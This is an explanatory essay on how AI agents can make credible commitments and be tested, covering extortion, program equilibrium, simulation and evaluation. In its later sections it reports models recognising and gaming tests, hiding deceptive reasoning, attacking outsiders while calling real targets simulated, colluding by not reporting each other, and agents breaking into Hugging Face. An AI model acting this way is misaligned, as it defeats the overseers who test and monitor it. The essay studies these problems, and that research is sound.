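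A truthful disclosure can also steer the other side. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives an example in which a cautious first player chooses the branch with the better worst case. If the second player says nothing, the first goes right and the second gets 2 points. If the second truthfully commits to a particular reply on the left, the first goes left and the second gets 3. The second player reveals this commitment because doing so earns it an extra point, and it would have no reason to reveal one that helped only the first player.

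### When credible threats become extortion

The devices that make promises credible can also make threats credible. In the payment game, Tit-for-Tat's threat is credible without a device, because withholding from a defector earns 1 point instead of 0. But carrying out many threats would hurt both sides. Suppose the valve maker's agent demands a price rise worth 5 points and threatens to stop deliveries if the pump maker refuses. If deliveries stopped, the valve maker would lose 2 points and the pump maker would lose 8.

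| Valve maker's payoff, pump maker's payoff | Pump maker would give in | Pump maker would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **Valve maker commits to the threat** | 5, −5 | −2, −8 |
| **Valve maker makes no threat** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the valve maker can't commit to its threat, the pump maker can refuse, because in a single encounter the valve maker would lose 2 points by carrying out the threat and gain nothing. But if software will stop deliveries automatically, the pump maker does better to give in and lose 5 points than to refuse and lose 8. The same software could also deter the pump maker from withholding payment, so it can support cooperation as well as extortion.

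The pump maker can protect itself with a policy of never giving in, provided the valve maker believes it. If the valve maker thinks the pump maker will give in with probability g, it expects to gain from the threat when 5g exceeds 2(1 − g), that is, when g is above 2/7. To deter the threat, the pump maker therefore has to convince the valve maker that it is at least 71 percent likely to refuse. An agent with an opaque policy may intend to refuse every time and still receive the threat, because it can't show that intention. If both sides commit themselves before seeing what the other did, the stoppage goes ahead and they lose 10 points between them.

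An agent that refuses to give in to threats also has to distinguish extortion from ordinary bargaining and fair retaliation. A supplier that stops deliveries because a customer hasn't paid is enforcing an agreement. If the supplier stops them to get a higher price, it might be extorting the customer, or it might have found another buyer who will pay more.

Deterrent threats can also trap both sides. If two agents have bound themselves to Grim trigger and a payment fails by accident, each loses about 20 points at d = 0.9, and neither can call off the punishment. The firms could limit the damage by agreeing on an end date or a clause that lets them cancel the punishment together. But a rival that expects to negotiate an end to the punishment has less reason to fear it.

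Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) propose another remedy in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Before their agents bargain, the owners change the game so that, however the bargaining goes, both owners do at least as well as they would have otherwise. In the example, the two firms could agree to replace the stoppage with a brief delay, in which the valve maker loses 1 point and the pump maker loses 3. They would tell their agents to bargain as if a full stoppage were still at stake. If the agents then make threats, give in and refuse as often as before, the only change is that a failed negotiation does less harm. The improvement is called safe because the owners don't have to predict how the bargaining will go.

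This depends on the agents really treating the new game like the old one. The pump maker would be tempted to tell its agent the truth, because it would now lose only 3 points by refusing, compared with 5 by giving in. The valve maker would be tempted too, because it would now lose 1 point instead of 2 if its threat failed. Each owner must therefore be able to verify the other's instructions, which would require something like the attested prompts described earlier.

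Baumann has proposed a related remedy, called a surrogate goal, that one side can adopt alone. The owner makes its agent care as much about something harmless as about what the owner values, hoping that an extortionist will threaten the harmless thing instead. This works only if the harmless thing takes no more effort or resources to threaten, and if the agent responds to such threats just as it would have responded to real ones.

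### Making offers to an AI system believable

The two firms can at least turn to a bank or a court. An AI developer's offer to its own model, such as a reward for reporting a flaw in the model's training, is harder to believe. The model can't check whether the developer will pay, and developers often put models in invented situations to test them. If 99 of every 100 such offers are tests and the model can't tell which are real, it should give a new offer a 1 percent chance of being real.

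The research organisation Forethought has drafted an honesty policy to help institutions make their offers believable to AI systems. Such a policy is meant to turn non-binding statements into commitments. For example, an institution could reserve a particular phrase for statements it guarantees are true and never use that phrase in a test. The institution would have to give up some useful tests, and the AI system would need evidence that it had done so.

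A developer that broke its word would have little to fear from the model, which it could retrain or replace. Any penalty would have to come from outsiders, such as auditors or courts, or from later models that learn about the breach and stop cooperating. The developer could also train a model to trust the reserved words whether or not they were true, so the model's trust would not show that the developer was keeping its promises.

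## Can agents cooperate by reading each other's programs?

Suppose the pump maker and the valve maker will trade only once, so neither can retaliate later. Each firm writes a program that reads the other firm's program and then decides whether to pay. The firms can still cooperate, because each program can base its move on how the other works. Howard introduced this idea in 1988 and Tennenholtz formalised it in 2004, according to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011). A program equilibrium is a set of programs that can read one another, where no player gains by changing only its own program.

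### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program for the Prisoner's Dilemma has one rule: if the other program's text is identical to this one, cooperate, and otherwise defect.

If both firms submit it, the texts match and each firm gets 3 points. If the valve maker switches to any other program, the texts differ and the pump maker's program withholds payment. The valve maker then gets 1 point if its new program also withholds and nothing if it pays, so switching leaves it worse off. In the ordinary one-round game, switching to defection would have raised its payoff from 3 to 5, because the pump maker's move would have stayed the same.

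Reading each other's programs makes it possible for agents to cooperate but doesn't guarantee that they will. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

The arrangement also breaks easily. If the valve maker's programmer types one extra space, the two programs still follow the same rule, but their texts differ, so both withhold and each firm gets 1 point instead of 3. The firms therefore have to agree on the exact text beforehand and install every update together. Tennenholtz showed that similar programs can support any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone, but *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls these equilibria very brittle.

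People use looser versions of the same idea. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of sellers that promise to match any competitor's price. Rivals can read a seller's promise and see that they would gain little by undercutting that seller, so the sellers can all charge the monopoly price at their customers' expense. Duclaux and colleagues similarly worry that two AI agents assigned to check each other's work might cooperate by not reporting each other.

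### Cooperating on proof

One way to fix the brittleness is to judge the other program by what it does instead of how its text reads. A proof-based program searches all proofs up to a certain length for one showing that the other program cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. An extra space in the other program's text makes no difference. If its proof system proves only true statements, the proof-based program also can't be exploited, because it cooperates only when the other program does.

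The outcome is less obvious when two such programs meet, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other does. It seems that the pump maker's program would need an infinitely long proof, since it would have to prove that the valve maker's program can prove that the pump maker's program cooperates, which in turn depends on what the pump maker's program can prove, and so on.

Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, solves this problem. It states that if a proof system can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", then it can prove P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P had a short enough proof, both programs would find it and cooperate, so P would be true. The proof system can prove this from the programs' code. It can therefore prove P by Löb's theorem, and both programs cooperate.

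The theorem avoids the endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let L be the sentence "If L has a proof, then both programs cooperate." Logicians know how to write such sentences in arithmetic.
2. Suppose L has a proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that L has one. Combined with L itself, this proves that both programs cooperate.
3. The programs find that proof, so they cooperate.
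4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if L has a proof, then both programs cooperate. That is exactly what L states, so they amount to a proof of L.
5. Since L has a proof, step 2 now supplies a proof that both programs cooperate.

The argument is finite, and neither program has to run the other. But their search limit must be high enough for them to find the proof.

The outcome also depends on what a program does when it finds no proof. Duclaux and colleagues studied a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other defects. When it meets the stricter program described above, the trusting program cooperates and the strict one defects. This is because swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other, and turns any valid proof into another of the same length, so the two must make opposite moves. The strict program can't be exploited, so it must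 be the one that defects. With a long enough search limit, two strict programs both cooperate, so by the same symmetry two trusting programs both defect. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The method is hard to use on programs written by strangers. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that no general procedure can determine what an arbitrary program will do. A proof-based program defects when it can't find a proof that its partner will cooperate, which protects it from exploitation but means it may defect against a partner that would have cooperated. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers formal verification hopeless in practice if an adversary wrote the code. In a 2013 tournament he cites, programs received each other's code, but the three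 most successful entries ignored it and played randomly.

### Simulating the other program

A program can also run the other program to see what it does. If both programs always did this, each would simulate the other simulating it, and neither would finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with randomness. Its program cooperates immediately with a small probability e. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how that program would act against it, and copies that action.

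When two copies meet, they start a chain of simulations, and each program in the chain ends it with probability e. Let N be the expected number of programs that run. The first one always runs, and with probability 1 − e it starts another chain with the same expected length. Therefore

N = 1 + (1 − e)N, which gives N = 1/e.

At e = 0.05, a chain runs 20 programs on average, and fewer than 1 percent of chains run more than 90. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move of the one after it, so both firms always pay.

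Oesterheld compares his program to Tit-for-Tat, with the simulation taking the place of the previous round. The program always cooperates with a cooperator and cooperates with a defector with probability e, so in the payment game it behaves like Generous Tit-for-Tat with f = e. A rival gains nothing by cheating as long as e is at most 1/3, the same limit as for Generous Tit-for-Tat with a very patient rival.

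| e | Average number of programs run | What a defector earns | What the program earns against a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.40 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.04 | 0.99 |

A smaller e requires more computing but leaves less for a defector to gain. All of this assumes that the other program can't tell a simulation from the real decision. If it could, for example by checking whether a real bank account was connected, it could pay in the simulation and withhold payment in the real decision.

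The two firms can also cooperate if they use different methods. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that a simulation-based program and a proof-based one form a cooperative equilibrium.

Simulation becomes harder with more than two players. With three firms, each program would have to run the other two, and each of those would run two more. At e = 0.1, this process has only a one-in-nine chance of ever finishing. Cooper and colleagues prevent endless simulation by having each program first determine its own time step, then control the randomness of the programs it simulates so that they are on earlier steps. The programs can then reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's method could, but only if they all have access to the same random numbers.

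### Can language models read and write such programs?

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models can predict a strategy's behavior from its code. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked the models whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025.

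| Version of the code | o4-mini's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% |
| Comments removed and class names masked | 88.0% |
| All names replaced with meaningless text | 84.2% |

The model evidently didn't depend on recognising a name like "TitForTat", though it may have seen the strategies themselves in training. Across the models tested, accuracy was significantly lower on programs that use randomness, which made up 85 of the 239. Some of these errors were unavoidable. A program that defects at random 5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of never defecting in ten rounds, so nobody could reliably predict the result from its code.

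The question in this test is also the less useful one for the pump maker, because a model can answer it correctly for Tit-for-Tat or Grim trigger without noticing that these strategies retaliate. Their code shows the retaliation, which a record of on-time payments would not, but this benchmark doesn't measure whether models can find it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents write programs and play against each other. All the agents ran on Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025. One type aimed only to maximise its score, another aimed to do so cooperatively, and a third could deceive its opponent where that helped. Each pairing played ten runs of ten stages. At every stage, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and wrote a new one, which played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or a coin-collecting game. The programs could also read each other's current code while they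 played.

The agents told to deceive did not substantially outperform their opponents. They and the pure score-maximisers exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. One deceptive agent in the coin game planned to hide its calculation of the opponent's next move behind a decoy function that looked like a simpler rule, but its finished program did not include the decoy. The instructions banned comments in the code, which removed an easy way to mislead a reader. The experiment used one model and ten runs per pairing, so it is weak evidence that deception fails in general.

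It is also weak evidence for program equilibrium. The programs inspected their opponents' code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved to simple variants of Tit-for-Tat that responded to past moves, so ordinary retaliation could sustain cooperation. When the researchers calculated which types would spread in a large population, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while pure score-maximisers took over in the coin game.

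In a separate experiment, two copies of the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program meant to cooperate with similar programs. The copies did not coordinate on the text, yet their programs cooperated in 85.5 percent of moves over ten 20-round games. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. Testing for similarity is much less brittle than requiring an exact copy. But the instructions suggested crude tests, such as counting how often the words "cooperate" and "defect" appear in the code. A hostile programmer could easily fool such a test, and the experiment included no hostile programs.

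### Strategies written in plain language

In August 2026, Glass published an experiment in which each player writes its strategy in ordinary prose instead of code. One player, the dictator, receives 60 units and either splits them equally with a recipient or keeps them all. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both strategies and decides what the dictator's strategy requires. Nine strategies played both roles against one another and against themselves. The table shows five of them.

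| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Anyone who would share with it | 59.1 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperators, except those who are generous to exploiters | 59.0 |
| Chivalry | Anyone who would share with an unconditional sharer | 57.7 |
| Generous | Everyone | 48.1 |
| Selfish | Nobody | 40.4 |

The seven conditional strategies all beat Generous and Selfish. Four of the nine strategies took everything from Generous. These were Selfish, which takes from everyone, and three others that did so because they could read that Generous shares unconditionally. For each of Generous and Selfish, some other strategy did at least as well against all nine strategies and better against at least one.

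The choice of judge made little difference. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with 97.5 percent of the original decisions and Claude Fable 5 with 96.3 percent. But when two Mirror strategies meet, each shares only if the other would, so "both share" and "both take" are equally consistent, and the judge chose "both share". With Löb's theorem or Oesterheld's small chance of cooperating, the programs themselves determine the outcome, whereas here it depends on which option the judge picks.

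Strategies with well-intentioned designs can still fight each other. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous to discourage generosity towards exploiters, and Chivalry punishes any program that takes from Generous. When the two met, each took everything from the other. Two firms that publish sensible rules about retaliation could end up in a similar conflict if they disagree about how to treat a third firm.

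These results come from a single-author preprint, and the ranking depends on which nine strategies took part. The payoffs also favour sharing, because a player gains about five times as much from receiving a share as it loses by giving one. Most importantly, the judge carries out each strategy as written, so no player can publish Mirror and then keep the money.

### Readable agents that keep learning

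An agent may also keep learning after its rival has read it. *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (Hutter, 2021; first released in 2020) studied pairs of simple learners that could predict how they would act against each other. They repeatedly played a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and adjusted their policies after each round. To keep them from predicting each other endlessly, each learner had to act without predicting the other at least one time in a thousand.

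Learners that treated the opponent's policy as fixed ended up defecting, even though policies like Oesterheld's were available to them. When Hutter started them close to such a policy, they cooperated for a few hundred steps and then began to defect. Against a partner that is already cooperating, a learner does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally, because this avoids setting off retaliation by accident. But as each learner moves toward unconditional cooperation, its partner becomes less likely to face retaliation for defecting.

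Learners that accounted for how their own policy would change the opponent's learning did much better, averaging about 29 of the 30 points available from mutual cooperation. Only the learners that ignored each other's learning failed to cooperate, though Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite this experiment as showing that transparent learners don't reach cooperation.

The same methods were less reliable in the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Reading each other's policies doesn't settle which one should swerve. In some pairs, both learners tried to force the other to swerve and went straight, the worst outcome for each.

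### If the agent is a neural network

The main objection to this approach is that modern AI agents aren't readable programs, since nobody can yet predict from a language model's weights what it will do in every situation. Lin and colleagues say this obstacle has kept program equilibrium largely theoretical. They propose that agents write their policies as ordinary source code, which a language model can read and answer with code of its own. Their method worked in several coordination games and a cooperative foraging task. The players in these tasks mostly want the same thing, so the results don't show that the method would work when one side could gain by cheating.

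The valve maker could use the same approach for a single decision. Its agent could remain a neural network that negotiates, answers emails and plans orders, while a ten-line program decides whether to pay the pump maker. If the two companies deal with each other every month, that program could be Tit-for-Tat. The pump maker could then read the program to see how it would respond to a late payment, without having to test it.

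The pump maker can rely on this only if the short program, and nothing else, decides whether the money moves.

| What the pump maker needs | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The program it read is the one that runs | The valve maker publishes Tit-for-Tat and runs always defect |
| Only that program can order, stop or reverse the payment | A manager cancels the payment after the program has ordered it |
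| The valve maker can't replace the program before the payment is final | It reads the pump maker's program and then switches |
| The program receives true information | The valve maker feeds it a false report that the pump maker paid late |
| The program doesn't ask the neural network what to do | The ten lines are readable, but the decision is as opaque as before |

Attestation can help with the first requirement, but a bank or escrow service would have to enforce the second by accepting payment orders only from the agreed program. Without that, the argument for program equilibrium fails. If a manager can secretly cancel the payment, the valve maker gets 5 points instead of 3 by cancelling, and the pump maker's program cannot respond because the text it read was genuine. The pump maker would expect this and withhold too.

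The fifth requirement limits what firms can delegate. A short program can check a date and compare two payments, but it can't judge whether a batch of valves is faulty. If payment depends on quality, the program has to get that judgement from an inspector or a model, and both firms then have to trust the source.

The program also controls only the payment. Even if it is certain to pay on time, the valve maker's neural network can still ship the pump maker's order late.

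## Can tests or internal inspection show how an agent will behave?

Nobody can read a neural network the way the pump maker could read a ten-line payment program. The pump maker might still learn how the valve maker's agent behaves through a black-box test, which here means running a copy of the agent through simulated months of trade.

Suppose the copy pays on time in all n trials. If its true rate of withholding payment is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a 95 percent upper bound on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 300 trials the bound is about 1 percent, and with 3,000 it is about 0.1 percent. If the copy withheld payment once in 300 trials, the bound would be about 1.6 percent.

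The bound covers only situations drawn in the same way as the tests. Running one invoice 300 times shows only how the agent treats that invoice. Rare temptations are a bigger problem. Say the agent pays every invoice except those above $1 million, which make up one in 2,000. A random sample of 300 invoices has an 86 percent chance of containing none of these, so the agent would probably pass the test and later withhold the payment that mattered most. The tester has to look for such cases deliberately. If the agent paid in 300 trials with invoices above $1 million, that would bound its nonpayment rate for those invoices at about 1 percent. Other trials could cover the last month of a contract, or a customer too weak to strike back.

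A tester also has to test for retaliation deliberately, because an agent whose partner always pays on time has nothing to retaliate against. A copy is much better for this than the live agent. The pump maker loses 17.7 points by probing a live Grim trigger agent, but the tester can give a copy a record of two good years, pay late once, see what happens, then restart from the same record and pay late twice.

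A few trials may be enough to show that an agent retaliates often enough to deter a single late payment. At d = 0.9, a rival gains nothing from paying late once if the agent retaliates at least 74 percent of the time. If the agent retaliates in all of ten trials, the 95 percent lower confidence bound on that rate is 74 percent. Showing that the agent withholds without provocation less than 1 percent of the time takes about 300 trials.

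Asking an agent what it would do is quicker, but the answers can be misleading. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reports experiments by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The researchers placed seven models partway through a simulated cybersecurity task, where the next step was to attack an outsider. Six of the seven often went ahead in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said the attack would harm real people. The gap between what the models said and what they did depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the outsider was real, they found a clear gap in three models.

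### When a test creates trust

Because a test costs money, the agent's owner may bet that the other side will skip it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. In the main example, an investor can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI agent. If the agent cooperates, each side gains $25,000. If it defects, the company takes $150,000 and the investor loses the $100,000. If no test is available, the investor keeps its money in the bank.

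If a test costs $7,000, there is an equilibrium in which the investor tests five times out of six and otherwise trusts blindly, while the company tells its agent to defect 7 percent of the time. Testing every time wouldn't be an equilibrium, because the company would then always cooperate and the investor would do better to save the fee. At a 7 percent defection rate, defections cost an investor who trusts blindly $7,000 on average, the same as a test. The company earns $25,000 by cooperating and averages the same by defecting, since a defection earns it $150,000 the one time in six that the investor doesn't test. On average, the investor ends up $16,250 ahead and the company $25,000 ahead.

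A cheaper test would make the company defect less often, but it would not make the investor test more often. At $1,000, the investor would still test five times out of six, and the company would defect only 1 percent of the time. Above $20,000, the test is not worth buying. At any positive price, the investor may refuse to deal at all if it expects the company to defect almost always.

A test doesn't help in a single round of the payment game, because a pump maker that learns the valve maker will pay still does best by withholding. Tests help when the tester wants to cooperate with a trustworthy partner, as the investor does, or when later rounds give it a reason to cooperate.

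Simulation can also leave both sides worse off. Kovařík and his co-authors give the example of two people considering a profitable business together, in which one would protect the profits with a password. If the other can easily simulate that person's choice of password, they will steal the money, so the first person refuses to start the business. Someone running a copy of the valve maker's agent could similarly learn its lowest acceptable price.

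Even a free test can hurt the tester. If the valve maker knows that the pump maker will test its agent and then choose the best reply, it can install an agent that refuses any price below $41. A pump maker that values the valve at $42 will find this out and pay $41.

These results assume that the test reveals the agent's next move. But a language model's choices are partly random, so a test may reveal only how often the agent cooperates. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) shows that this randomness can eliminate the benefit of testing. In the paper's version, the investor gains $20,000 if the agent cooperates and loses $100,000 if it defects, and a test costs $2,000. Investing is worthwhile on average if the agent cooperates more than 83 percent of the time, so the agent's owner sets the rate at about 83 percent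 and no higher. The investor's expected gain is then less than the cost of the test, so the investor stops testing, and without a test it does not invest.

Trust recovers if the investor can also choose safer terms, which earn $10,000 if the agent cooperates and lose $25,000 if it defects. The investor now prefers the full terms only if the agent cooperates at least 88 percent of the time. The owner earns more under the full terms, so it raises the agent's cooperation rate to 88 percent, and the investor expects to gain nearly $6,000 before paying for the test. This works only if the agent doesn't know which terms it has, which would be hard to arrange with a purchasing agent that can see the size of each order.

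### If the agent recognises the test

Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and temporarily reduced emissions. In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use this case to show that a system can defeat a test without understanding or wanting anything. They then give an example in which a company runs a coding agent through 1,000 tests before using it 10,000 times. There is a 50 percent chance that the agent is misaligned, which here means it prefers to write insecure code once in use. The company deploys the agent only if it finds no insecure code in the tests.

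| Misaligned agent | Chance that it passes all 1,000 tests | Chance that an agent that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Defects 1 percent of the time, whatever the setting | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Chooses its defection rate, but can't tell tests from real use | 37% | 27% |
| Always recognises a test | 100% | 50% |

The agent in the middle row chooses to defect in about one in 1,000 uses. A higher rate would probably get it caught, and a lower one would gain it little after deployment. If it passes, it defects about ten times in the 10,000 uses. Testing therefore catches this agent most of the time and limits the harm when it doesn't. If the agent recognises every test, a clean result provides no information about how it will behave after deployment.

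When an agent can sometimes tell tests from real use, the value of further tests depends on which of the two contains the giveaways. Suppose real use often includes something no test can imitate, such as confirmation from a real bank. The agent can cooperate whenever that sign is missing and defect when it appears, and more tests would not catch it. If the giveaways are usually in the tests instead, an invoice without one suggests to the agent that the situation is real. The agent then has reason to defect, so a test with a realistic invoice can catch it.

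### Do current models notice tests?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to sort 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each beat their predecessors. The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked to, not whether they do so unprompted or act on it.

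There is evidence that some models behave differently when they think they are being tested. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a joint study with Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The researchers trained two models not to withhold or distort information covertly. The rate of such actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini, but the models also became more aware of being tested. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed thoughts about testing from the models' written reasoning and decreased when they added them. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. On conversations that resembled real ones, the training reduced deception only from 31.4 to 14.2 percent, although OpenAI warns that these figures are not directly comparable with the covert action rates.

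Later findings are mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tests models that control simulated robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous episodes when its reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39 percent when it didn't. Järviniemi and colleagues tested seven models, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did not attack. They think its awareness of a possible test may be part of the reason.

However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only five of 25 models complied with requests at rates that differed by more than 1 percent between contexts. The effect evidently varies with the model and the task, so testers can't apply the same correction to every result.

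Testers can at least check whether their tests look realistic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the developer's model mentions being tested during safety tests and during real use. On most of the safety tests, the rate was close to that in real use. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that what models learn about evaluations in training may make them act more safely even when they never mention a test.

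These studies measure misconduct, not retaliation between trading partners. An agent that behaves more gently when it suspects a test might overlook a late payment that it would punish in real trade. The pump maker would then expect more cooperation and less retaliation than it would get. The valve maker might prefer the pump maker to make the opposite mistake, and could train its agent to look tougher in tests than it is.

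### Reading intentions from inside

Inspection can reveal why an agent acted, which the action alone does not show. An agent that pays on time might do so from habit or to avoid retaliation, and its written reasoning may indicate which. A pump maker that read "if we withhold payment, we will lose this supplier" in a buyer's reasoning would know that its reputation for retaliating had influenced the decision to pay.

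But owners can train an agent to write more agreeable reasoning. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* describes an OpenAI model that was penalised for showing deceptive reasoning and eventually learned to hide the signs while continuing the behaviour. If customers chose suppliers by how friendly their agents' reasoning sounded, suppliers would have a motive to train agents to sound friendly. Järviniemi and colleagues found in 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos 5 often used invalid arguments in its reasoning to treat real targets as simulated, which makes misconduct harder to catch by reading that reasoning.

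A network's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, are another source of evidence. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* reads them with a method called the Jacobian lens. The method estimates how a small change in each layer's activations would affect the final layer, on average. It uses that estimate to turn the activations at any point in the text into a ranked list of words the model is poised to write, at that point or later.

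In round 17 of one game against Tit-for-Tat, the word "exploit" appeared in these lists 605 tokens before the model wrote it. The model briefly considered that its opponent might be playing Tit-for-Tat, then focused on being punished and exploited, and defected. Across all 250 games, words about exploitation appeared internally but never in the text in 73.9 percent of rounds, and words about punishment did so in 70.6 percent.

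Such a readout is evidence that a concept was active in the model's computation, even if the model mentioned it only later or never. It doesn't show who is exploiting whom. The word "exploit" could appear in the readout whether the model represents a risk of being exploited or a plan to exploit someone else, and the pump maker would want to respond very differently to those two cases.

The readouts are also a poor way to tell opponents apart. The researchers split each piece of reasoning into 40 segments and counted a segment if a punishment word appeared among the top 20 candidates anywhere in it. They counted 70 percent of segments against Tit-for-Tat, 59 percent against an opponent that always cooperated, and 74 percent against one that moved at random. A punishment word has so many chances to appear in a segment that finding one there means little.

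It is also unclear whether these concepts caused the decisions. The study did not test whether removing a concept from the activations changes the model's move, and it describes the internal representations as guiding the decision, not as its only cause. A readout would be a more useful warning if someone had measured how often it precedes a real defection. Even a good detector would raise many false alarms when defection is rare. If an agent plans to withhold 1 percent of its payments, and a detector catches 90 percent of these plans but flags 5 percent of honest payments, only about 15 percent of the detector's warnings are correct.

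Someone with access to a model's activations can also change them to improve a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. The researchers had created this quirk themselves, so the method may work less well on a model whose quirks are unknown.

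All these methods examine an agent in a particular situation, so an inspector who wants to learn how it reasons after a late payment still has to present it with one.

### Asking a third party to look

The pump maker will rarely get the weights it would need to inspect activations. The valve maker may not have them either, if it rents the model from a developer. Black-box access is easier to grant and may still help. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs could sustain more cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as they learned more about each other, even when their knowledge was incomplete.

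A third party could get deeper access and report the results without passing on the weights or the prompt. In the study with OpenAI, Apollo could read reasoning that OpenAI hides from ordinary users. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a closer arrangement, in which independent evaluators work inside an AI developer with access similar to an employee's. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

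In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The investigators could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Even a trusted evaluator working on-site may therefore see only part of what it needs. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting such assessments. The assessments concern how developers manage their own AI, but an evaluator could use the same kind of access to test how a purchasing agent reacts to late payments.

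Such a report is valuable only if the evaluator can publish bad news. Charnock and colleagues recommend letting the developer remove sensitive details but not unfavourable findings, and having the evaluator state whether anything removed matters to the conclusions. Sometimes the evaluator should not issue a report at all. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. An evaluator paid only when it issues a certificate would find it harder to decline.

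A supplier may also hire several evaluators and show only a favourable report. Suppose 70 percent of suppliers' agents are reciprocators, and an evaluator passes 95 percent of these and 10 percent of the rest. An agent that passes a single evaluation then has a 96 percent chance of being a reciprocator. If every supplier hires five such evaluators, whose mistakes are independent, 41 percent of the agents that are not reciprocators will get at least one pass. An agent with a favourable report then has only an 85 percent chance of being a reciprocator. Publishing every assessment, including abandoned ones, would remove this advantage.

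If all customers rely on the same evaluator, they share its mistakes. A report describes the agent only as it was during the assessment, so customers would also need attestation that the same agent is still running. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, which would also help an evaluator notice changes.

The three kinds of evidence are useful for different questions.

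| Evidence | About cooperation | About retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box tests | A limit on how often the agent withholds in situations like those tested | How often and how long it retaliates, if the tester provokes it |
| Internal inspection | Clues to why it pays, and so whether it would still pay if the reason disappeared | Clues to whether it treats a late payment as an accident or an attack |
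| Third-party report | Results from private temptations that the supplier would not show a customer | Results from provocations, without risk to a live relationship |

A detailed report on retaliation could help a customer exploit the agent. If a pump maker read that a valve maker's agent stops cooperating only after the third late payment, it could pay late twice without penalty. The evaluator could instead report only whether any pattern of late payments it tested earned the customer more than paying on time. The tolerant agent would fail that check, and the valve maker could make it stricter before any customer learned how many late payments it had tolerated.
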